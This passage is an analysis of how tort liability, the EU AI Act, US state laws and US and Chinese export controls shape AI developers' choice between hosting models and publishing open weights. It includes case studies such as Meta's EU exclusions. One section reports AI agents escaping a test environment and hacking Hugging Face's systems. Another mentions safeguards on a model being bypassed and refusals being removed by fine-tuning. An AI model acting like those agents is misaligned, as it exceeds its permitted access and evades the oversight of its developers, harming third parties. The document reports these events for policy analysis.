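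Weil's proposal could be limited to dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but courts would probably still resist it. They have generally refused to extend this form of strict liability from people who use dangerous things to the companies that sell them, and an activity becomes harder to classify as abnormally dangerous as it becomes more common. A legislature could ignore both obstacles, but it would have to decide at what point an ability to find software flaws becomes abnormally dangerous.

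Strict liability might not push developers towards hosting at all if victims cannot trace attacks. The following figures are invented and use the $4bn of recoverable losses:

| | Hosted | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that victims can trace it to the model | 60% | 10% |
| Expected cost under strict liability | $2.4m | $2m |
| Chance that a court finds the developer careless | 25% | 75% |
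| Expected cost under negligence | $0.6m | $1.5m |

In this example, open release makes an attack five times as likely but costs the developer less than hosting under strict liability. Under negligence, it costs more than hosting because a court is more likely to find the open developer careless. If victims could trace half of the attacks that used open weights, open release would cost the developer $10m under strict liability, which would then strongly favour hosting.

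### Losses larger than the developer can pay

Once a disaster would use up a developer's assets and insurance, a worse one costs it nothing extra. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer that has $5bn in assets and whose model could cause a $200bn catastrophe. It can choose between three safety programmes, which cost $10m, $50m and $200m. If it is strictly liable and risks losing all its assets, its choices look like this:

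| Safety programme | Remaining risk | Programme cost plus the developer's expected loss | Programme cost plus society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic, $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced, $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive, $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

The developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. Negligence law can lead to a better outcome because a developer that takes reasonable care is not liable. If courts regard the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will spend $50m on it rather than face a total expected cost of $60m with the basic one.

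Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. With these figures, that incentive is too small, because the developer would have to spend an extra $190m to avoid an expected loss of $50m. It would keep the basic programme even if courts demanded the comprehensive one. Neither form of liability can make a developer fully account for a loss 40 times its assets, so van der Merwe and colleagues also want safety regulation.

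The problem is worse for small developers, which have far less to lose than large hosts. A university group or start-up may be able to publish a model that it could never afford to host for millions of users. If such a developer has only $2m, a 1-in-200 chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $10,000, however great the damage to everyone else.

Insurers could help by paying victims more than the developer owns and by charging safer developers less. Choi expects insurance to become important if courts hold AI developers liable for negligence, whether companies insure themselves and their employees or AI engineers have to buy their own cover, as doctors do. But insurers need to estimate the risk, which Ramakrishnan notes is difficult because general-purpose models can be misused in so many ways. Courts may treat this difficulty as a reason to limit liability. In 2012 California's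 Supreme Court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for dangerous parts that others had used with its product, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against such risks.

A hosted model is probably easier to insure than published weights, because the insurer can require monitoring, examine the incident record and raise the price at renewal. Published weights may still be causing harm years after the policy has ended.

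### The Hugging Face lawsuits

A developer can face claims over an attack even if it has not released the model involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. No outside criminal had misused them. Two lawsuits over who is responsible are now in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither relies on an ordinary negligence claim.

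Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first suit on 29 September. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges unfair competition and says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. It also alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused the agents to access them, without permission. LASST wants an injunction against such access and against unfair business practices that threaten serious public harm. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

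LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law could matter for open weights too, since it covers the original developer and anyone who modifies the model. But it would not stop a developer from blaming a human criminal, as in the electricity case.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta says that the company endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that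 the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Even if a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents as a separate violation, the penalties would total only $3.5m. The state's other demands could cost OpenAI much more. It wants the company to give up profits from the alleged violations, return money or property it improperly obtained, and stop the practices that created the alleged nuisance. An order to stop those practices could restrict how a developer tests its models before it decides whether to host or publish them.

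## What safety and export laws require of each kind of release

Safety regulation imposes compliance costs on a developer even if its model never harms anyone. Some duties apply before release, such as testing the model, documenting how it works and publishing an assessment of its risks. Any developer can meet these, whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights. Duties that apply after release, such as shutting the model down, correcting it or reporting incidents, depend on the developer still controlling the model, or at least learning how people use it.

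Legal duties that continue after release burden open-weight developers most. If a law required developers to be able to stop every copy of a dangerous model within a day, a host could comply easily but an open-weight developer could not, so the law would in effect ban open release. The European and American laws described below mostly avoid going that far. Export law in the United States tends to favor open release, because publishing a technology can take it outside the rules altogether.

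### The European exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, including large language models, since 2 August 2025. It gives their developers four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

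A developer is exempt from the documentation and product information duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use. Cooley points out that the copyright policy and training summary are still required. The policy must respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining.

A serious developer will probably write most of the documentation anyway, so the exemption saves it little work. The remaining duties are also the most useful to copyright claimants. A publisher can read in the summary where the training data came from, then test the downloaded weights for text from its own books.

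The European Commission interprets "open-source licence" strictly. Under its guidelines of July 2025, which do not bind the courts, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires separate permission once a product has a certain number of users. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences qualify, but Llama 3.1's does not because of its threshold of 700 million monthly users. A licence may include narrow restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, but it may not charge for access to the model.

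### Models with systemic risk

The exemption disappears if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The table applies the formula to three open-weight models from 2024.

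| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Only the largest Llama model exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat that model on many tests with less than a tenth of the computation, because it uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one.

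The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. An open-weight developer can evaluate its model as well as a host can, but it will learn of incidents mainly from the press, researchers and users who choose to report them.

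The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice helps developers comply with the Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that, because open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release, the Code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. The Code's security measures apply only until the developer publishes the weights, because published weights no longer need protection from theft. The measures do not apply at all to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download, so an open release by one company can lower the security costs of its closed rivals.

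Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals. Most people who fine-tune open weights therefore take on none of a provider's duties.

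The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €20m could therefore still be fined up to €15m. Developers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned delays to the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and left the duties described here in place.

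The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A host could comply within hours, but would lose its European revenue. An open-weight developer could take down its download page and ask others to remove their copies. Its safest way to avoid such an order is to stay out of the European market, and some licences now exclude European users.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and RAISE

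The best-known attempt to impose a shutdown duty was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100m to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut their models down fully and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500m of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

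Open-source supporters feared that the bill's shutdown requirement would make Meta or a university responsible for switching off copies on other people's computers. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, narrowed the requirement in the final text to models and modified versions that the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights would have had to shut down only its own servers.

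The bill's treatment of modified models would have mattered more. The original developer would have had to consider what others might do to its model, and would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned version unless somebody had spent more than $10m and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on the fine-tuning. If a criminal had spent $500 removing a model's refusals, the modified model would still have been the original developer's responsibility. The developer would not have been automatically liable for that version, but it could not have published the weights if they, or a cheaply modified version, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a sufficiently dangerous model, this pre-release duty would have prevented open release much as an impossible shutdown duty would have.

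Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies on disclosure. New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to SB 53. The version the legislature first passed forbade developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the amendments removed that prohibition.

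| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Who has the full set of duties | Developers with more than $500m in annual revenue | Developers with more than $500m in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
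| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Duty to shut models down | None | None |

Both laws require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. These duties barely distinguish between hosting and open release. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, which covers a download as well as an API. It also requires developers to explain how they secure model weights, but only unreleased ones.

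In practice, the incident rules may require less of open developers than of hosts. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. A host that finds someone using its model to plan an attack must report it by that deadline, but a developer whose open model runs on a stranger's computer may never find out. California does not require that developer to monitor for incidents. This spares open developers an impossible task, but it gives the state less information about the models that nobody can recall.

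Both laws are far too weak to decide a large company's choice between hosting and open release. A $1m fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all the duties. University groups have no such revenue, and few could afford 10^26 operations anyway. Congress may also replace both laws. A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

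### Washington's unpublished framework

Federal review is formally voluntary for now. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

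Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in the same month, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing this happen to competitors, a developer may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. The administration finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner lists questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments.

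Cooley notes that the framework reportedly does not apply to open-weight models. If so, a company that hosts a model faces up to a month of government scrutiny that it could avoid by publishing the model's weights, even though only a host could fix a problem found later. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this does not justify exempting them from duties to reduce risk. The argument is strong for review before release, because testing costs an open developer no more than it costs a host, and a government has no good opportunity to ask for changes once the weights are out.

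An exemption in an unpublished document is also an unreliable basis for a business decision, because the administration could change it without telling anyone except the companies concerned.

### Published technology in American export law

American export controls restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technical information to other countries. Under the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations, telling a foreign national in the United States about controlled technology can count as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

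The regulations do not apply to "published" technology or software, meaning anything that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion protects scientific exchange and free speech, and it also reflects the fact that a licence requirement cannot keep information from people who already have it.

Open weights fit the exclusion well if anyone may download and redistribute them. Weights that a developer shares with 20 vetted laboratories do not fit it, because those laboratories may not redistribute them. If the weights were on the control list, the developer might need a licence for each foreign laboratory, or even for a foreign researcher at an American one, but it would not need one for weights it had already made public.

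The Biden administration built this distinction into its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations on the control list and left published weights off it. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each advance in open models would have narrowed the controls on closed models. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department as saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

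### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

With that rule gone, models were not on the control list when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter on 12 June 2026. Such a letter is a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly over shipments of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

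The Commerce Department acted after a company that works with both Anthropic and the government bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

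Commerce's power to act as it did is doubtful, whoever was right about the danger. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology to a foreign person. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

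Commerce could argue that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. According to the Harvard Law Review, the comparison with ordinary software does not help the government, because programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not cover such access.

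Another theory is that the model's answers are controlled technology. An article in Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. Under this theory, hosts would have a reason to filter such answers, but the letter to Anthropic named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and access to Fable 5 had returned by 1 July. The episode still changed the risk of hosting, because even an order with a weak legal basis can stop a company's sales for two weeks, and few companies would ignore one in the hope of winning later. In the exposure formula, such an order belongs in R, the cost of remedies other than money. A company that earned $10m a day from the affected models would have lost up to $190m in the 19 days from 12 June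 to 1 July.

### What such an order could do to published weights

If Anthropic had planned to publish Fable 5's weights on 15 June, the letter of 12 June would have had a stronger legal basis than it did against the hosted service, because weights are what Rozenshtein calls "the cleanest fit" for export controls. Weights are the technology itself, and giving them to foreigners looks much more like an export than answering their questions does.

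Anthropic could have replied that publication would take the weights outside the regulations. No court has decided whether the government can use an "is informed" letter to stop a developer from publishing weights. Such an order would also raise a constitutional question because it would forbid publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include speech protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

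If Anthropic had published the weights on 11 June, the letter would have come too late. Under current regulations, the published file would no longer have been subject to export control, and, as with VibeVoice, taking down the page would not have removed the copies already made. Export law therefore gives a developer that fears an order a reason to publish before the government has examined the model, which is very bad for safety.

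The Commerce Department could narrow the export-control exclusion for published material. It has done so for computer files that let a machine make a gun, which have been controlled since 2020 even when posted online. A similar rule for the weights of dangerous models would make it an offence to publish them without a licence, and could put American websites that kept distributing them at legal risk. One objection, raised in a Just Security article, is that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access without addressing misuse inside the United States.

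Once foreign users have the weights, export controls have to restrict something else those users need. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so cloud companies and chip suppliers are obvious places to apply controls, but the government has no such option for models small enough to run on a laptop.

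### China's draft controls

China has proposed export controls with a different scope. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt.

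A Chinese company could therefore keep a restricted model on servers in Shanghai and sell access to customers in Brazil without an export licence, but it would need one to install the same model in a data centre in São Paulo. The June order, by contrast, cut off access for Anthropic's foreign customers even though the weights never left the company's servers.

The exemption for public technology protects models that Chinese companies have already released, such as the existing Qwen models. It is less clear whether it protects a new model, which is not public until its release. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company might need permission to publish a restricted model for the first time. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, so the draft's effect depends largely on which models count as restricted. Until the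 final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

If China adopts the draft unchanged, its export law will slightly favour hosting models in China. American export law now favours open release if the developer publishes before the US government objects.

| | Foreigners use a hosted model | New weights go online | Weights are already public |
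|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce required a licence in June 2026, on doubtful authority | Probably outside the rules once published, but an order beforehand is untested | Outside the rules |
| China's draft | No licence | Simplified licence, if the model is restricted | Exempt |

### Civil and criminal liability in the Senate

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several senators wanted to hold AI companies responsible for hacking. At a hearing on 30 September, the Republican Josh Hawley described his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’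 actions, lawmakers say*).

The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which was written with human hackers in mind. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the existing law can apply to a company whose agent broke into a system without a human telling it to. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm testified that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws in such cases, and encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

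The bill deals with intent by setting separate tests, which 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

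Hawley had earlier spoken of punishing "reckless" design, which suggests that a developer would have to disregard a known risk. The test 葉 describes for developers, "should have known," is easier to meet. That is the language of negligence, and people are rarely sent to prison for negligence. Murphy has said that executives could face jail if their products cause damage.

The bill's effect on open-weight developers depends mostly on what "reasonable safeguards" means. A host can point to account checks, filters and a team that investigates abuse, while an open-weight developer can point to refusals trained into the model, which a criminal can remove by fine-tuning. If a court found such refusals reasonable because nothing better exists for downloadable models, the bill would add little to the legal risk of publishing. But if the court compared them with a host's safeguards, publishing any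 model that is good at hacking could be a crime.

The developer might also argue that it never made an agent. The software that lets a model run commands and pursue a goal often comes from someone else, and a person who connected downloaded weights to such software could be both the agent's developer and its operator under the bill. This argument would suit a company that published only weights, but it would be weaker for one that trained its model specifically to work as an agent and advertised it that way, as many now do.

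Criminal liability would affect the choice between hosting and open release more than its probability suggests. A company can insure against damages or charge customers more to cover them, but neither keeps a convicted executive out of prison. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of prosecution may lead a company to keep its weights private if it expects only a modest profit from publishing them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July, would bring back the shutdown duty. It would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their most advanced models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500m a year from AI and generally to models that used at least $100m of computing, with penalties of up to $20m a day. If the duty included copies on other people's machines, a company that published a covered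 model could owe up to $7.3bn a year for copies it had no way to shut down. If the duty included only copies the company controls, as in the final version of SB 1047, it would hardly affect open release.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Like the AI LEAD Act, they will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January. At the hearing, most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed competition with China. Some in Washington would rather act against Chinese open models directly, for instance by making companies liable for hosting them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to an article in Lawfare. Liability for hosting would leave the weights free to download but put the legal risk on American cloud companies. If those companies stopped offering the largest models, users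 who cannot afford their own hardware would lose access to them.

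## How far the law explains what developers have done

Developers rarely cite fear of a lawsuit when they explain a release. They also want revenue, users and a good reputation, and any of these can lead to the choice the law would favour. The useful cases for judging the law's influence are therefore those in which a developer would probably have acted differently under different law.

### What would count as evidence

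Some evidence separates legal motives from other motives much better than the rest:

- **A choice that varies by jurisdiction.** If a company offers a file in London and withholds it in Paris, the model has the same cost, quality and dangers in both cities. The reason is probably the law or the people who enforce it.
- **A choice that varies with the training data.** If a company publishes models trained on freely licensed works and hosts the others, copyright is a likely reason. The models may differ in other ways too, which makes this evidence weaker.
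- **The developer's own statement.** A company would rather sound responsible than frightened, and an admission that its model might infringe copyright could help a claimant in court.

The strength of a piece of evidence can be written as a ratio:

strength = P(choice | law mattered) ÷ P(choice | law did not matter)

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers exclude Europe from 60% of the releases that law influenced and from 5% of the others. An exclusion is then 12 times as likely when law played a part, so seeing one would raise an estimated 20% chance of legal influence to 75%. If developers cite safety for 50% of the first group and 40% of the second, citing safety is only 1.25 times as likely when law played a part, and seeing it would raise the same estimate to about 24%.

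### Llama in the European Union

In July 2024 Meta said it would soon release a multimodal Llama model, which could work with images as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The terms of Llama 3.2, released that September, granted no rights in its vision models to people living in the EU or companies based there. The model pages on Hugging Face also blocked downloads from the EU, as Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded at the time. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeated the exclusion in 2025.

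Europeans could still download the text-only models. The terms of Llama 3.3 included the exclusion even though the model cannot process images. When ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether the exclusion applied, Meta's team replied that the model was text-only.

Axios reported that Meta's complaint concerned the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, rather than the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and had sent Europeans more than two billion notifications explaining how to opt out. In June 2024 it was ordered to pause. The United Kingdom has a nearly identical law, but Meta planned to release the model there because it saw less uncertainty. How regulators applied the law therefore seems to have mattered more than its wording.

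The exclusion still allowed products built on the multimodal models to be sold in Europe. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based outside the EU could build such a product, even with developers in its European offices, and sell it to Europeans. A company based in the EU could not build the same product. The exclusion would therefore have done little to protect European users from a harmful model. It makes more sense as a way to limit Meta's direct dealings with European licensees, or to make European businesses complain to their governments. The second motive would also be a response to the law, but an attempt to change it rather than to comply with it.

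Meta dropped the exclusion after the dispute over training data eased. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator reviewed a revised plan and let the training go ahead. According to Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company placed Muse Spark, a hosted multimodal model, on the EU market on 8 April 2026, the day it launched. In August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta published the weights of another multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no regional exclusions.

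Llama is the clearest case of law influencing a release, but the law affected where Meta released its vision models, not whether it chose hosting or open weights. Meta did not offer Europeans hosted access to those models instead. When Meta's own assistant reached the EU in March 2025, it could only chat in text.

Tencent has gone further than Meta. The licence for its open video model HunyuanVideo, published in December 2024, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent gives no reason in the licence, but it is hard to think of a commercial motive for excluding users in only those places.

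### Music models and their training data

Music is a good subject for the training-data test because record companies sue readily, while stock libraries offer developers a lawful alternative. In January 2023 Google described MusicLM, a model that turns written descriptions into music, and said it had no plans to release the model. The researchers had trained it on 280,000 hours of music but did not say where the recordings came from. They acknowledged a risk of misappropriating creative work and tested the model for memorization. When given up to ten seconds of a training clip, the model produced an exact match to the rest in less than 0.2% of cases and an approximate match in about 1%.

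Four months later Google let the public try MusicLM through an app that refused requests naming particular artists. Copyright law would encourage a cautious company to keep the weights on its own servers and block the riskiest requests, as Google did. But Google also kept its leading image and language models of the time private, including ones that raised quite different concerns. It would probably have withheld MusicLM's weights anyway, so the decision is only weak evidence that the law influenced Google.

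A later Google model adds a little to the evidence that legal exposure affects what developers release. In June 2025 Google published the weights of Magenta RealTime, a music model trained on about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music. Stock libraries exist to license recordings, and instrumental tracks have no lyrics for a model to reproduce. But by then Google was more willing to publish models of all kinds, so the training data may not have been decisive.

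Stability AI offers a cleaner comparison because it released two music models two months apart. In April 2024 it launched Stable Audio 2.0, a hosted commercial service that could produce three-minute tracks. Stability had trained the model on recordings from AudioSparx, a stock music company, under an agreement with that company. In June it published the weights of Stable Audio Open, which could produce only 47 seconds of audio. It trained this model on 486,492 recordings from two free archives, all under Creative Commons licences that permit reuse, and had a content-recognition company check the music from one of the archives, Freesound, for copyrighted recordings.

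Revenue can explain why Stability gave away the weaker model, but not why it assembled different data when it could have published a cut-down model trained on the AudioSparx recordings. A likely reason is that permission to train a model for a hosted service does not necessarily include permission to release the weights publicly. If so, the obstacle was a contract backed by copyright. Stability may also have wanted to repair its standing with musicians after its head of audio resigned in November 2023 over the company's view that training on copyrighted work was fair use.

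The same company had published Stable Diffusion in 2022 after training it on images scraped from the web. Meta published the weights of MusicGen in June 2023 after training it on 20,000 hours of licensed music, but a month later it published Llama 2 without disclosing the sources of its training text. Neither company had a general rule that open models need licensed data. They were more careful with music, where they could license enough recordings and expected a legal dispute if they did not.

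### Reasons that companies give

OpenAI gave three reasons in June 2020 for selling GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the weights. Fees would pay for its research, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse. It added that nobody could adjust access to an open model that turned out to be harmful.

None of these reasons was about liability. OpenAI knew about the copyright question and had told the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2019 that legal uncertainty over training imposed substantial costs on developers. But nobody had yet brought a major lawsuit over a language model's training data, and the reasons OpenAI gave are enough to explain the decision.

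When OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, the New York Times and many authors were suing it. Fear of those lawsuits would have been a reason to keep the weights private, since any claimant could use published weights to measure what the model had memorized. OpenAI published them anyway under the Apache 2.0 licence, saying it wanted to serve organisations that could not use its proprietary models and to spread AI made in the United States.

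Competition probably mattered more than OpenAI's announcement suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in January 2025 that the company may have been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, as Nobel and colleagues report. He wrote this 11 days after DeepSeek published R1, an open Chinese model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests.

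The law may still have affected which model OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI trained gpt-oss only on text, with an emphasis on science and programming, so novelists and newspapers would probably find less of their work in the weights. OpenAI did not say it chose this emphasis for legal reasons, and technical users would have wanted it anyway.

Companies discuss legal risk more openly with investors. In its annual report for 2023, Meta warned that third parties might use its openly released AI for improper purposes, including copyright infringement and cyberattacks, and that this could expose the company to legal liability. It also said it might have no insight into or control over what they did. Meta released Llama 3 two months after filing the report.

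The warning shows that Meta's lawyers had noticed the risk of open release, but it does not show that the risk changed a decision. Shareholders can sue a company that fails to disclose an important risk, so companies tend to list every risk they can think of. The risk factors that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to go public are even weaker evidence, because Anthropic has never published Claude's weights and there is therefore no change in its release policy to compare with its warnings.

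### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta was the best-known American advocate of open weights until 2025. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as Nobel and colleagues note. Meta launched Muse Spark the following April with hosted access only. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had met with a middling reception.

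Legal exposure does not appear to have driven this change, since Meta broadly kept its models open when the law became more dangerous for open developers and closed them when the danger receded.

| Legal development | What Meta did next |
|---|---|
| June 2025: Judge Chhabria rules for Meta over Llama's training | July 2025: Zuckerberg signals more caution about open release |
| March 2026: the Cox ruling narrows secondary liability | April 2026: Meta launches Muse Spark without publishing its weights |
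| 31 July 2026: the Munich court rules against Suno over songs stored in its model | 10 August 2026: Meta publishes Muse Glimmer's weights |
| 2 August 2026: the European Commission gains power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 15 October 2026: Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open |

The timing makes it unlikely that Meta was responding to these rulings. It does not rule out every legal motive, because companies plan releases months ahead.

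Commercial explanations fit the timing of Meta's decisions better than legal ones. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta appeared to close its models to chase Anthropic and OpenAI, then returned to open weights as the cost of running AI surged and businesses wanted more control. The August release came with a long essay in which Zuckerberg complained that American "restrictions" benefit "foreign labs" (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) interprets the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from rivals that keep their models proprietary.

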